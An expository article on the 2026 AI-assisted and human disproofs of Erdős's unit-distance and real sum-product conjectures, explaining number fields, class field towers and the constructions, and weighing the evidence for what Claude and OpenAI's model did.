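# Claude and the real sum-product conjecture: the June 2026 claim of an autonomous disproof

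## The claim of June 2026 and the mathematics behind it

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed the sum-product conjecture in the 1970s. It concerns how many different sums and how many different products can be made from pairs of numbers in a finite set. Erdős conjectured that for a large set at least one of these two counts must come close to the largest value possible. On 3 June 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that Claude, the company's language model, had autonomously resolved this conjecture over the real numbers.

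"Resolved" here means "disproved". Claude constructed arbitrarily large sets of real numbers for which both counts are lower than the conjecture allows. Thomas Bloom, Will Sawin, Carl Schildkraut and Dmitrii Zhelezov had published a disproof a week earlier, on 27 May, in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026). Alpöge claims that Claude reached its own disproof without access to theirs. When the blog Computational Complexity (2026) covered the news on 7 June, it credited the counterexample to humans and joked that they had used "a thought-to-be-obsolete tool called thinking".

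The statement came from Alpöge's own posts, with files on Anthropic's site, rather than from a company announcement. The proof is an eight-page paper on Anthropic's file server, *A counterexample to the Erdős–Szemerédi n^{2−ε} sum–product bound over R*, which names no author. Anthropic did publish a post in its own name about a later result, on the Riemann zeta function, and that post counts Alpöge among its "own mathematicians". The June claim therefore rests on the word of one well-qualified employee and a document that any number theorist can check. Checking the document settles whether the mathematics is right, but not how much help Claude had.

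The main dates are close together:

- 20 May 2026: OpenAI announces that one of its models has disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem Erdős posed in 1946 (Marcus (2026) quoted the post in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*).
- 27 May: Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov publish their disproof of the sum-product conjecture for real numbers.
- 28 May: Ingo Althoefer posts a better constant for their theorem, which he obtained with ChatGPT 5.5.
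- 3 June: Alpöge writes that Claude has resolved the conjecture autonomously.
- 19 July: Claude Fable 5, working with Alpöge, finds a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old open problem, as reported in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

Bloom and colleagues write that OpenAI's unit-distance result inspired them to return to the sum-product problem, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists their paper as "subsequent research". By the time Alpöge posted, it had been public for two weeks that number fields of large degree (explained below) could be used to disprove a famous conjecture of Erdős.

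### Sums against products

For a finite set A of real numbers, |A| denotes the number of elements in A. The sum set A+A consists of all sums a + b, and the product set AA consists of all products ab, where a and b are elements of A and may be equal. In 2019 Quanta Magazine described the problem using a grid with the numbers of A along the bottom and up one side. One fills the cells with either sums or products, then counts the distinct entries.

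The addition table for a set of ten real numbers has 100 entries. At most 55 of them can be different, because a + b equals b + a, and at least 19 always are.

| Set of ten numbers | Distinct sums | Distinct products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, …, 10 | 19 | 42 |
| 1, 2, 4, …, 512 | 55 | 19 |

The sums from the first set are the whole numbers from 2 to 20. Its products are the entries of the ten-by-ten multiplication table, of which 42 are different. The powers of 2 instead have fewer products than sums. Multiplying two of them adds their exponents, so the products are the powers of 2 with exponents from 0 to 18. Adding two different powers gives a number whose binary form has exactly two ones, and their positions show which powers were added. Doubling a power gives a number with a single one, whose position also identifies the power. No two pairs share a sum, so there are 55 different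 sums, the maximum possible.

Even spacing keeps the number of sums low, and constant ratios keep the number of products low. The conjecture is that no large set can have much of both. Precisely: for every ε > 0, every sufficiently large finite set A satisfies

max(|A+A|, |AA|) ≥ |A|^(2−ε).

The ε is necessary because the multiplication table rules out the stronger statement that one of the two sets always has at least some fixed fraction of |A|^2 elements. Erdős showed in 1955 that the number of distinct entries in the N-by-N table, as a share of N^2, tends to zero as N grows. The share shrinks very slowly, though, since the number of distinct entries stays above roughly N^2/(2 log N), and a loss of that size does not contradict a conjecture about exponents.

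A disproof needs a power saving, meaning a fixed c > 0 and arbitrarily large sets A for which |A+A| and |AA| are both at most |A|^(2−c). The value of c can be tiny, and *A counterexample to the Erdős–Szemerédi n^{2−ε} sum–product bound over R* has c = 0.00001. With a c that small, the factor |A|^c does not reach 2 until A has 2^100,000 elements, a number with about 30,000 digits. Nobody could have found such a set by trying examples on a computer, so a disproof requires a construction and a proof that it works.

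### From 1976 to 2025

Most accounts attribute the conjecture to a 1983 paper by Erdős and Endre Szemerédi. Bloom and colleagues trace it to Erdős's 1976 survey of open problems, *Some recent problems and results in graph theory, combinatorics and number theory*, in which he says he first made the conjecture 18 months earlier. He wrote there that it "presumably holds" for integers, real numbers and complex numbers, but that he could not prove a far weaker bound, |A|^(1+ε), even for integers.

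A year later, Erdős (1977) extended the question from pairs to sums and products of r elements in *Problems and results on combinatorial number theory III*. He expected at least |A|^(r−ε) different values, and called this "extremely difficult" unless he was overlooking something obvious. He and Szemerédi had by then noticed that Gregory Freiman's results on set addition imply that the number of sums and products grows faster than |A|. Proving a lower bound of |A|^(1+c) for some fixed c > 0 still looked very hard to them.

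In *On sums and products of integers* (1983), Erdős and Szemerédi proved that for some constant c > 0 every set of n integers has more than n^(1+c) different sums and products. They also constructed a set consisting of all products of a fixed number of distinct small primes, with the primes and the number of factors chosen so that every element is below some limit x. The set has about x^(2/3) elements and its sums all lie below 2x, so it has few sums for its size. It also has fewer products than one would expect, because a number with many prime factors can be split into two elements of the set in many ways. Together, the sums and products number at most n^(2 − c/log log n). This is a bigger saving than the multiplication table gives, but it is not a power saving, because the exponent still approaches 2 as n grows. Erdős and Szemerédi suspected that this bound was close to the true minimum.

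They were more guarded about the real numbers than Erdős had been in 1976, writing that the conjectures "perhaps" remain true there. Erdős had always been interested mainly in the integers. The real version, which turned out to be false in 2026, therefore mattered less to him, although forty years of later work had made it a central problem in its own right.

Much of that work was on lower bounds, meaning exponents s for which one can prove that the larger of |A+A| and |AA| is always at least about |A|^s. In 1997 György Elekes turned the question into one about lines and points. For each pair a, b in A (leaving out a = 0), draw the line y = a(x − b). For every c in A, the point (b + c, ac) lies on this line, and its coordinates belong to A+A and AA. This gives about |A|^2 lines, each passing through at least |A| points of a grid that has |A+A| times |AA| points. A theorem of Szemerédi and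 William Trotter limits how many times a given number of lines can meet a given number of points. Here it implies that the grid has at least a constant times |A|^(5/2) points, so the larger of |A+A| and |AA| is at least about |A|^(5/4).

József Solymosi improved this twice. His 2009 argument shows that |A+A|^2 · |AA| is at least |A|^(4−o(1)), where o(1) stands for a quantity that tends to zero as A grows. If both sets had fewer than |A|^(4/3) elements by some fixed power, that product would be too small. The exponent 4/3 then stood as a barrier until Sergei Konyagin and Ilya Shkredov got past it, barely. The reference page *Sum-product exponent for the reals* lists the whole sequence:

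| Year | Who | Exponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | Elekes | 1.25 |
| 2005 | Solymosi | 1.2727 |
| 2009 | Solymosi | 1.3333 |
| 2015–16 | Konyagin and Shkredov | 1.33338, then 1.33384 |
| 2019 | Shakan | 1.33428 |
| 2022 | Rudnev and Stevens | 1.33504 |
| 2025 | Bloom | 1.33543 |
| 2025 | Cushman | 1.33560 |

Adam Cushman's record exponent is 4/3 + 10/4407. In the sixteen years after Solymosi's result, the exponent had risen by a little over 0.002 and was still far below the conjectured value of 2.

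A counterexample with exponent slightly below 2 contradicts none of these theorems, because the exponents they establish are well below 2. Bloom and colleagues point out that most of the proofs are geometric and combinatorial and use no number theory. They therefore apply to every finite set of real numbers, whereas the counterexamples depend heavily on the arithmetic properties of their elements.

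### Number fields, by way of a + b√2

The elements are algebraic integers in number fields of large degree. One small field is enough to introduce nearly all the vocabulary.

A number field is the rational numbers enlarged by a root of a polynomial. For example, enlarging them by √2, a root of x^2 − 2, gives all numbers a + b√2 with a and b rational. Adding, multiplying or dividing two of these numbers gives another of the same form, such as (1 + √2)(3 − √2) = 1 + 2√2. This field has degree 2 because two rational coordinates, a and b, determine each element.

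Both √2 and −√2 are roots of x^2 − 2, and a correct arithmetic calculation stays correct if you replace √2 by −√2 everywhere. The field therefore fits inside the real numbers in two ways, which number theorists call its embeddings. The first, σ1, sends a + b√2 to itself, and the second, σ2, sends it to a − b√2. For example, 3 + √2 has a value of about 4.41 in the first embedding and about 1.59 in the second.

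A field of degree d has d embeddings, some of which may involve complex numbers. If the cube root of 2 replaces √2, the degree is 3 and only one of the three embeddings is real. A field whose embeddings are all real is called totally real, and both disproofs over the real numbers use such fields.

An embedding sends distinct elements to distinct numbers and preserves sums and products. So if S is a finite set in the field, the set of real numbers σ1(S) has exactly as many sums and products as S. One can therefore do all the counting inside the field, using all d embeddings, and apply σ1 only at the end to get a set of real numbers.

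#### Algebraic integers form a lattice

An algebraic integer is a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients and leading coefficient 1. In the example, the algebraic integers are the numbers a + b√2, where a and b are integers. Each is a root of x^2 − 2ax + (a^2 − 2b^2).

These numbers crowd together on the real line. The numbers 17 and 12√2 differ by only 0.029, and other pairs are closer still. Plotting each number x at the point (σ1(x), σ2(x)) in the plane spreads them out. The small number 17 − 12√2, for example, is at (0.029, 33.97), far from the origin. In this plot, the algebraic integers form a lattice, a regular grid of points generated by (1, 1) and (√2, −√2). Each cell of the grid has area 2√2.

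The square of that area is 8, the discriminant of the field. In a totally real field of degree d, the picture has d dimensions and each cell has volume √Δ, where Δ is the discriminant.

A large discriminant means large cells, and so few algebraic integers in any given region. To compare fields of different degrees, mathematicians use the root discriminant, which is the d-th root of Δ. For the field of √2 it is √8 ≈ 2.83.

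#### Why two algebraic integers cannot be close everywhere

Like 17 and 12√2, two algebraic integers that are close in one embedding are far apart in another. Bloom and colleagues and Claude both use the short argument that proves this.

The norm of an element is the product of its values in all the embeddings. For a + b√2 it is (a + b√2)(a − b√2) = a^2 − 2b^2. If a and b are whole numbers, the norm is also a whole number, and it is zero only when a and b are both zero, because √2 is irrational. Similarly, in every number field, the norm of a nonzero algebraic integer is a nonzero whole number.

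Now let x and y be two different algebraic integers. Their difference x − y is a nonzero algebraic integer, so its norm is at least 1 in absolute value. The norm is the product of the d numbers σi(x − y), so these cannot all be smaller than 1 in absolute value. So x and y differ by at least 1 in at least one embedding. For example, 17 and 12√2 differ by about 0.029 in one embedding and about 33.97 in the other, and the norm of their difference is 289 − 288 = 1.

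This limits how many algebraic integers fit in a box, meaning the set of those whose absolute value is at most M in every embedding. Cubes of side 1 centered at the points of the box do not overlap, because any two points are at least 1 apart in some coordinate. The cubes all lie inside a larger cube of side 2M + 1, so the box holds at most (2M + 1)^d points. Bloom and colleagues show that for M ≥ 1 it also holds at least M^d/√Δ points. In the field of √2 with M = 3, the upper bound is 49, the lower bound is about 3.2, and a count by hand gives 15.

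The upper bound limits the number of sums. If every element of a set is below M in every embedding, every sum of two elements is below 2M, so there are at most (4M + 1)^d sums, however many elements the set has. A set that fills its box densely therefore has few sums for its size.

#### Units form a second lattice

A set with few distinct products needs a structure like that of the powers of 2, but the powers of 2 grow too fast to stay in a box. Units work better. A unit is an algebraic integer whose inverse is also an algebraic integer. The only units among the ordinary integers are 1 and −1, but the field of √2 has infinitely many. For example, 1 + √2 is a unit because its inverse is √2 − 1, and the units in this field are exactly the integer powers of 1 + √2 and their negatives.

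The norm of a unit is 1 or −1, so a unit that is large in one embedding must be small in another. Taking the logarithm of a unit's absolute value in each embedding gives a point whose coordinates add up to zero. The unit 1 + √2 goes to (0.88, −0.88), its square to (1.76, −1.76), and so on in equal steps along a line. By Dirichlet's unit theorem, the points for the units of a totally real field of degree d form a lattice of dimension d − 1.

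The regulator R measures how widely spaced this lattice is. For the field of √2, it is the step length along one coordinate, log(1 + √2) ≈ 0.88. In higher degree, one takes d − 1 units that generate all the others (up to sign), writes their logarithms in d − 1 of the embeddings as a square matrix, and takes the absolute value of its determinant.

A box of units is the set of units whose absolute value lies between e^(−Y) and e^Y in every embedding. For Y = 3, these bounds are about 0.05 and 20, and the field ℚ(√2) has 14 such units, namely ±(1 + √2)^k for k from −3 to 3. The product of two units from the box lies in the larger box with 2Y in place of Y, which limits the number of distinct products.

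In degree 2, doubling the number of powers of 1 + √2 in the box requires doubling Y, which squares the permitted size e^Y. In degree d, the box contains at least Y^(d−1)/(√d · R) units. If R does not grow too fast, one can hold Y fixed and raise d, and the number of units grows exponentially with d while their size in each embedding stays below e^Y. Extending the geometric progression 1, 2, 4, … always adds larger terms.

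#### Towers of fields

The argument now requires totally real fields of ever larger degree d in which neither lattice becomes too sparse. This means that Δ and R can grow at most exponentially in d. Bloom and colleagues show that it is enough to keep the root discriminant bounded, since R is at most Δ in every totally real field of degree 2 or more.

The obvious way of raising the degree, adding square roots of more primes, fails because the root discriminant grows without limit. Adding √3 to the field of √2 gives a field of degree 4 with root discriminant 6.93, and adding √5 as well gives one of degree 8 with root discriminant 15.49.

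A better way is to enlarge a field without introducing new ramification. A prime ramifies when it acquires a repeated factor in the larger field, as 2 does in the field of √2, where it equals √2 times √2. An extension with no new ramification leaves the root discriminant unchanged. For example, the field of √10 has degree 2 and discriminant 40, so its root discriminant is √40, or about 6.32. Adding √2 to this field introduces no new ramification. The degree doubles to 4 and the discriminant becomes 1600, whose fourth root is also √40.

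Such extensions are tied to the failure of unique factorisation. Among the numbers a + b√10 with a and b whole, 6 factors both as 2 · 3 and as (4 + √10)(4 − √10), and neither factorisation refines the other. By class field theory, every number field has a largest unramified extension of a well-behaved kind called abelian. The degree of this extension, the Hilbert class field, is the class number, which measures how far unique factorisation fails and equals 1 exactly when it holds. The field of √2 has class number 1 and so has no larger extension of this kind, while the field of √10 has class number 2, which gives the step just described.

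Repeating this step from each new field produces a chain of fields called a class field tower. The tower that starts from √10 stops after one step, because the new field has class number 1. For a long time nobody knew whether every tower stops. In 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved that some go on forever, and in 1978 Jacques Martinet used such towers to obtain totally real fields of unbounded degree with bounded root discriminant. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna later showed that the bound can be as low as 857.57. In these fields, the density of the algebraic integers therefore drops by a factor of at most about 29, the square root of that bound, for each dimension.

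The degree has to grow with |A| because in a field of fixed degree the same counting saves only a constant factor, not a power of |A|. In both disproofs the degree grows roughly like log |A|. The ordinary integers lie in a field of degree 1, so neither disproof applies to them, and the integer case, which Erdős cared about most, is still open.

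## The unit-distance disproofs that came first

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be distance 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart on a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n. Erdős got more pairs by scaling the grid so that some longer distance between its points becomes 1.

On the grid of whole-number points, the vectors (1, 8) and (4, 7) both have length √65, because 1 + 64 and 16 + 49 both equal 65. Swapping coordinates and changing signs gives 16 vectors of this length. A point well inside the grid has 16 neighbors at distance √65, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances. There are this many vectors because 65 is 5 · 13, and both primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. A product of t different primes of this kind gives 4 · 2^t vectors. More primes mean longer vectors, which need a larger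 grid, so t can only be about log n/log log n for a grid of n points. Erdős's grid therefore has about n^(1 + c/log log n) unit distances for a fixed c > 0.

He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for some constant C, every large set of n points has at most n^(1 + C/log log n) unit distances. Mathematicians often quote a weaker form, n^(1+o(1)), which only requires the exponent to tend to 1, however slowly. A counterexample to the weaker form also refutes the stronger one, but not the other way round. The best proved upper bound is a constant times n^(4/3), which Joel Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter obtained in 1984.

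Alon, Bloom and colleagues describe in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* how much the problem meant to Erdős. He offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982 and $500 by 1995, though he consistently believed the conjecture was true.

### What OpenAI's model was given and what it proved

OpenAI (2026) announced a disproof on 20 May. It came from an unreleased general-purpose reasoning model that the company was running on a collection of Erdős problems. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or directed it at this problem in particular.

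OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* reprints the prompt and the model's original answer. The prompt, which was written by an AI, asks for a complete resolution of the sharper form of the conjecture. It describes what a proof and a disproof would each have to establish, gives no hint about which is right, and rules out partial progress. People started to read the answer only after an AI grading system judged it very likely to be correct. OpenAI's mathematicians examined it first, and outside mathematicians, including several number theorists, then confirmed the proof. One of them, Daniel Litt, writes that it did not take him long to be convinced.

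The theorem is that for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, there are n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. This refutes both forms of the conjecture, which is more than the prompt asked for. The model's original answer already contains this bound, so it does not come from later human editing. The answer gives no value for δ, but the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues gives about 6.24 · 10^(−38), and OpenAI reported that Will Sawin had raised this to 0.014.

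### How the proof works

If we treat the plane as the complex numbers, two points are at distance 1 when their difference has absolute value 1. We therefore need many complex numbers of absolute value 1 that lie in the same lattice.

They come from factorisation. The prime 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5 has absolute value 1. With t such primes, choosing which factor of each goes in the numerator gives 2^t directions, all with a common denominator. This is Erdős's grid again, and it has the same limitation that more directions require more primes, which make the denominator larger.

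The model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the field. It took a totally real field L of degree f and added i to get a field K. If L is chosen well, each of the t primes splits into f conjugate pairs of factors in K, compared with one pair in the Gaussian integers. This gives 2^(tf) ways to choose one factor from each pair, while the denominator stays the same.

These factors are prime ideals, which take the place of prime numbers in fields where unique factorisation fails, and a product of ideals need not correspond to any number in the field. However, the ideals fall into h classes, where h is the class number of K, and the ratio of two ideals in the same class corresponds to a number α. There are only h classes, so at least 2^(tf)/h of the choices share one. The ratio of each of these to one fixed member of that class gives a different α. Dividing α by its complex conjugate then gives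 a number of absolute value 1 in every embedding of K.

So the number of directions depends on how 2^(tf) compares with h. In a class field tower the root discriminant stays bounded, so h grows at most exponentially with f. The model showed that one can make enough primes split all the way up a tower for 2^(tf) to outgrow h, leaving at least e^(γf) directions for some fixed γ > 0.

The model took as its points the numbers in K with the fixed denominator that lie inside a disc of fixed radius R in every embedding, after shifting this lattice slightly to get a good count. Adding one of the directions moves a point by exactly 1 in each embedding, so if R is large, enough points stay inside. Each point then has, on average, at least e^(γf/2) neighbors at distance 1, and there are at most e^(Bf) points for some fixed B. The average number of neighbors is therefore at least a fixed power of the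 number of points at every level of the tower.

### What was new

According to Alon and colleagues, the new ingredient is that the degree of K tends to infinity. Much of the rest already existed. Number theorists had counted numbers of absolute value 1 in a single fixed field of this type, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had built towers in which infinitely many primes split. Coding theorists had long used class field towers to construct codes and dense sphere packings. High-dimensional lattices are a natural thing to try there because those problems are themselves high-dimensional, whereas the unit-distance problem is about the plane.

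Sawin gives a concrete reason why people missed it. The natural generalisation of Erdős's grid fixes a field and lets the box of points grow. This gives Erdős's bound whichever field you choose. A field of degree 200 looks no better than one of degree 2, so nothing suggests trying a sequence of fields. The gain appears only if the size of the box stays fixed while the degree grows.

Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine contributors, had looked for a counterexample using varying fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree increase, but calls this "a very scary dynamic". The sizes of the primes, the box and the discriminant all change at once, so it is hard to keep any intuition about which matters. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that a group with the expertise of these nine would have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying this one. But nobody had a reason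 to assemble such a group, since most people who knew the problem believed the conjecture. She also warns that one success doesn't show how often AI systems have announced wrong proofs.

### Where the model turned to fields of growing degree

OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* summarizes the model's reasoning, but OpenAI did not publish the raw reasoning. The summary is therefore better evidence for which ideas the model tried than for exactly how it arrived at them.

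The model first tried elementary constructions such as hypercubes, roots of unity and overlapping grids, but none beat Erdős's grid. It then observed that every finite set of points can be replaced by one with algebraic coordinates and the same unit distances, although their degree might be enormous. It initially treated this as an obstacle to proving the conjecture, then considered that counterexamples might come from the enormous degree and wrote, "Number fields deserve a closer look."

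The model's first serious candidate, which did not involve primes, used fields of degree d with both real and complex embeddings, and a group of units that have absolute value 1 in a chosen complex embedding. The number of independent units in this group can be proportional to d. With a box of size about d, the model estimated around exp(d log log d) directions, where Erdős's bound allows only exp(Cd). It spent many pages looking for the mistake.

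The model eventually stopped because of an objection about the shape of the lattice formed by the logarithms of these units. It had argued that the lattice's cells are small enough in volume, and the objection was that a badly skewed lattice might still have hardly any points in the cube where they were needed. This objection was mistaken. By a 1936 theorem of Johannes van der Corput, a cube centered at the origin contains at least roughly vol/2^k points of any lattice in k dimensions, however skewed, where vol is the cube's volume measured in cells. The factor of 2^k is harmless because the construction can absorb any exponential loss.

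The model moved on to ratios built from prime factors. The decisive passage begins "Suppose optimistically" and describes a hypothetical field of high degree in which one fixed prime splits completely. Arul Shankar, who read the reasoning for the companion paper, says that from here the model homed in on the proof quite methodically. It still had to deal with the class number and find suitable towers, but it already had the right kind of field and was letting the degree grow with the primes fixed.

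### Claude's disproof of the same conjecture

Alpöge's first test of Claude used this problem, after OpenAI had announced its solution. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* describes the procedure. Several isolated instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used the model Claude Mythos to develop approaches to the problem. One instance then summarised these approaches and passed them to further instances, which worked on them independently. Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model, though it reportedly found OpenAI's solution as well. Another model, Opus 4.7, prepared the version that Anthropic published.

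This account comes from Anthropic employees. It is also weaker evidence of discovery than OpenAI's run, because the people who set the test knew that the conjecture was false and could be refuted with number fields. The published proof is better evidence of what Claude did differently, since anyone can read it.

That proof, *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, is a 13-page paper with no named author. It uses units, much like the approach OpenAI's model abandoned.

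#### Unit vectors from a field with real and complex embeddings

The paper looks for solutions of u² + v² = 1 in a number field K. Any real embedding of K maps such a pair (u, v) to a vector of length 1 in the plane.

A totally real field does not work here. All its embeddings are real, so the equation forces u and v to lie between −1 and 1 in each of them, and only finitely many algebraic integers in the field do. A complex embedding removes this restriction, because u² can be a large positive number there and v² a large negative one.

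The field generated by the fourth root of 2 shows how this works. It has degree 4, with two real embeddings and one pair of complex ones. Take

u = 3 − 2√2 and v = 2^(1/4) · (2√2 − 2).

In the real embedding that sends 2^(1/4) to 1.189, u and v are about 0.172 and 0.985, and u² + v² = 1. In a complex embedding that sends 2^(1/4) to 1.189i, √2 becomes −√2 because it is the square of 2^(1/4). There u is about 5.83 and v is about −5.74i, so u² + v² is about 33.97 − 32.97, which is again 1.

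One solution gives infinitely many, because the powers of u + iv have the same form and so give new unit vectors, just as composing rotations gives a rotation. In general, the solutions correspond to the units u + iv of the larger field K(i) whose norm down to K, (u + iv)(u − iv), is 1. If K has r pairs of complex embeddings, the group of these units has r independent generators. The example has r = 1, and the construction needs r to grow in proportion to the degree.

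#### Points from a box

The points come from pairs (x, y) of algebraic integers in K, where x and y both lie in the box of size M. The paper plots (x/2, y/2) in one real embedding. It halves the coordinates because 2u and 2v are always algebraic integers, while u and v may not be. Adding (2u, 2v) to a pair moves the plotted point a distance of exactly 1. If x, y, 2u and 2v all lie in the box of size M/2, the new pair is still in the box of size M.

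So the number of unit distances is at least half the product of the number of usable norm-one elements and the number of pairs in the smaller box. Going from the larger box to the smaller one reduces the number of pairs by a factor that is at most exponential in the degree d.

To count the norm-one elements, the paper takes logarithms of their absolute values, which gives a lattice in r dimensions. It bounds the volume of a cell by an exponential in d, then applies van der Corput's theorem to find at least T^r/e^(C₁d) elements whose logarithms are at most T, where C₁ is a constant and T = log(M/4). OpenAI's model had identified this step as one that might fail.

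If r is a fixed fraction of d, the factor T^r can outgrow every exponential loss, provided that T is large enough.

#### The adjoined fourth root

The remaining task is to find fields of growing degree with bounded root discriminant, at least one real embedding, and many complex ones. The usual class field towers over a real quadratic field contain only totally real fields, so the paper modifies one of these towers.

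It starts with an infinite tower of totally real fields above the field of √D, where D = 3 · 5 · 7 · 11 · 13 · 17 · 19 · 23, and adds the fourth root of D, which is the square root of √D, to every field in the tower. √D is positive in half the embeddings of a tower field, and each of these extends to two real embeddings because the square root is real. √D is negative in the other half, and each of those extends to a pair of complex embeddings. The new field, of degree d, therefore has d/2 real embeddings and d/4 complex pairs, so r = d/4. The root discriminant remains bounded because the new tower is still unramified above its first field.

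OpenAI's model had also proposed this kind of modification. The OpenAI summary describes taking a totally real tower and adding the square root of an element that is negative in a fixed share of the embeddings. This would give enough units, but the model did not find a way to ensure that enough of them were small.

### Comparing the two results

| Result | Number of unit distances |
| --- | --- |
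| Erdős's grid | about n^(1 + c/log log n) |
| Claude | at least n^(1 + c₀ · log log log n/log log n), for infinitely many n |
| OpenAI's model | at least n^(1 + δ), for infinitely many n |
| Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter | never more than a constant times n^(4/3) |

Claude's bound refutes the sharper form of the conjecture, because log log log n eventually exceeds C/c₀ for any constant C. This happens only for extremely large n. The paper's argument gives c₀ = 1/192, so even for C = 1, the bound exceeds Erdős's only when log log log n is greater than 192. Claude's bound does not refute the softer form, because its exponent still tends to 1. OpenAI's theorem refutes both forms. Litt called Claude's result "a bit worse", according to The Decoder.

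The gap between them arises because Claude's paper sets M = d², so the box grows with the degree. Then log n is about 4d log d, while the logarithm of the average number of neighbors is only guaranteed to be at least about (d/4) log log d. The ratio of this lower bound to log n tends to zero.

The paper's lemmas don't require this. Suppose M is instead a fixed number, large enough that T^(1/4) exceeds the combined base of the exponential losses. The average number of neighbors is then at least exponential in d, and n is exponential in d, which gives n^(1+δ) unit distances for a fixed δ > 0, as in OpenAI's theorem. The δ would be tiny, but the softer conjecture would also be false. Claude had what it needed to prove this stronger theorem but did not state it.

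The paper also has a faulty proposition near the end. It is meant to show that the construction stays within the n^(4/3) limit, but it derives an upper bound on the number of unit distances from a lower bound. The main theorem does not use this proposition.

The statement that Claude's paper set out to prove has a machine-checked proof. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* is a complete formalization, in the proof-checking language Lean, of a one-page disproof credited to Alpöge. It shows that for every C there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1 + C/log log n) unit distances. The formalization establishes that the statement is true, but it checks only the one-page argument, not the 13-page paper.

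### The idea passed on

Timothy Gowers asked Sawin what hint would have helped an expert find OpenAI's proof. Sawin suggested trying a sequence of number fields of increasing degree while keeping the prime ideals bounded in size. That hint was available to anyone from 20 May. It applies well beyond unit distances, because a growing degree can turn a constant-factor gain into a gain that is a power of the set's size.

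Bloom predicted in the companion paper that many number theorists would look at other open problems in discrete geometry in the following months. The sum-product disproof followed within a week. Growing the degree later also gave a counterexample to a conjecture that came out of work by Elekes and Lajos Rónyai. The conjecture was that a polynomial f(x, y) takes nearly n² different values when x and y each range over n real numbers, unless f can be written as h(p(x) + q(y)) or h(p(x)q(y)) for some polynomials h, p and q.

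## The disproof by four mathematicians

Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov started from a set that Antal Balog and Trevor Wooley had used to refute a variant of the conjecture. The variant measures additive structure by how often sums coincide, instead of by how many different sums there are. The set consists of all products gp, where g comes from a short geometric progression G and p from an interval P. It has fewer sums and fewer products than a typical set of its size, but not by enough to contradict Erdős's conjecture.

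### Why the original example saves only a logarithm

Let G be the k powers of 2 from 1 to 2^(k−1), and let P be the positive odd numbers below an even number N. Every positive whole number is a power of 2 times an odd number in exactly one way, so the products gp, with g in G and p in P, are all different, and the set A of these products has kN/2 elements.

The elements of A are all below 2^(k−1) · N, so their pairwise sums are whole numbers below 2^k · N. Each product of two elements is a product of two odd numbers multiplied by one of 2k − 1 powers of 2. So there are at most (2k − 1)(N/2)^2 products, fewer than (2/k)|A|^2.

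With k = 10 and N = 1,024, A has 5,120 elements and |A|^2 is about 26.2 million. There are at most 1.05 million sums and 4.98 million products, so each count is less than a fifth of |A|^2.

A bigger saving in the products needs more powers of 2, and each extra power doubles the range of the sums. N has to be at least 2^(k+1)/k to keep the sums below the same fraction 2/k of |A|^2, so k can only grow like log |A|, while a disproof would need it to grow like a power of |A|. Saving a factor of 1,000 this way takes 2,000 powers of 2 and a set whose size has about 600 digits.

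Geometric progressions are too sparse for that, so Bloom and colleagues replace the powers of 2 with a box of units in a number field of large degree d.

### The construction

Take a totally real field of degree d whose discriminant Δ is at most D^d. The class field towers described earlier supply such fields for arbitrarily large d, with D = 857.57. Choose a number Y and a large whole number X.

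- G is the box of units whose absolute value lies between e^(−Y) and e^Y in every embedding.
- P is the set of algebraic integers whose value lies within 20% of X in every embedding.
- A is the set of all products up, with u in G and p in P.

The paper only requires the box P to be narrow enough, and 20% is a convenient choice.

The field of √2 shows what these sets look like. For X = 10, P has seven elements: 8, 9, 10 − √2, 10, 10 + √2, 11 and 12. For Y = 3, G has the 14 units listed earlier, ±(1 + √2)^k for k from −3 to 3. This gives 98 elements, which form 4,851 pairs. Two units from G multiply to one of 26 units, and two elements of P have one of 28 products, so there are at most 26 · 28 = 728 products. The sums lie in a box that contains about 160,000 algebraic integers, so the box gives no useful bound on their number. Making X much larger than e^Y would make the bound useful, but in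 degree 2 the saving would still be only logarithmic.

### Why no two pairs give the same product

The counts above rely on different pairs (u, p) giving different products. Each collision u₁p₁ = u₂p₂ between different pairs would make A smaller than planned, and too many would invalidate the comparison with |A|^2.

Suppose there is one. Then u₁/u₂ = p₂/p₁. The left side is a unit because it is a quotient of two units. In every embedding, p₁ and p₂ both lie between 0.8X and 1.2X, so the right side lies between 0.67 and 1.5. It is therefore enough to show that no unit other than 1 lies in that range in every embedding.

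The paper's Lemma 3.4 does this with the golden ratio φ = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618.

**Lemma.** If a unit u of a totally real field has absolute value strictly between 1/φ ≈ 0.618 and φ in every embedding, then u is 1 or −1.

*Proof.* Let α = u^2 + u^(−2) − 2 = (u − 1/u)^2. It is an algebraic integer because both u and 1/u are. Each embedding sends u to a real number x and α to (x − 1/x)^2. The golden ratio φ satisfies φ − 1/φ = 1, so |x − 1/x| < 1 whenever 1/φ < |x| < φ. Every embedding therefore sends α to a value in [0, 1).

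If α were not zero, all these values would be strictly between 0 and 1, and so would their product. But their product is the norm of α, which is a whole number. Hence α = 0, which means u^2 = 1, and u is 1 or −1. ∎

In the construction, u₁/u₂ cannot be −1 because p₂/p₁ is positive. Therefore u₁ = u₂, and then p₁ = p₂. There are no collisions, so |A| = |G| · |P|.

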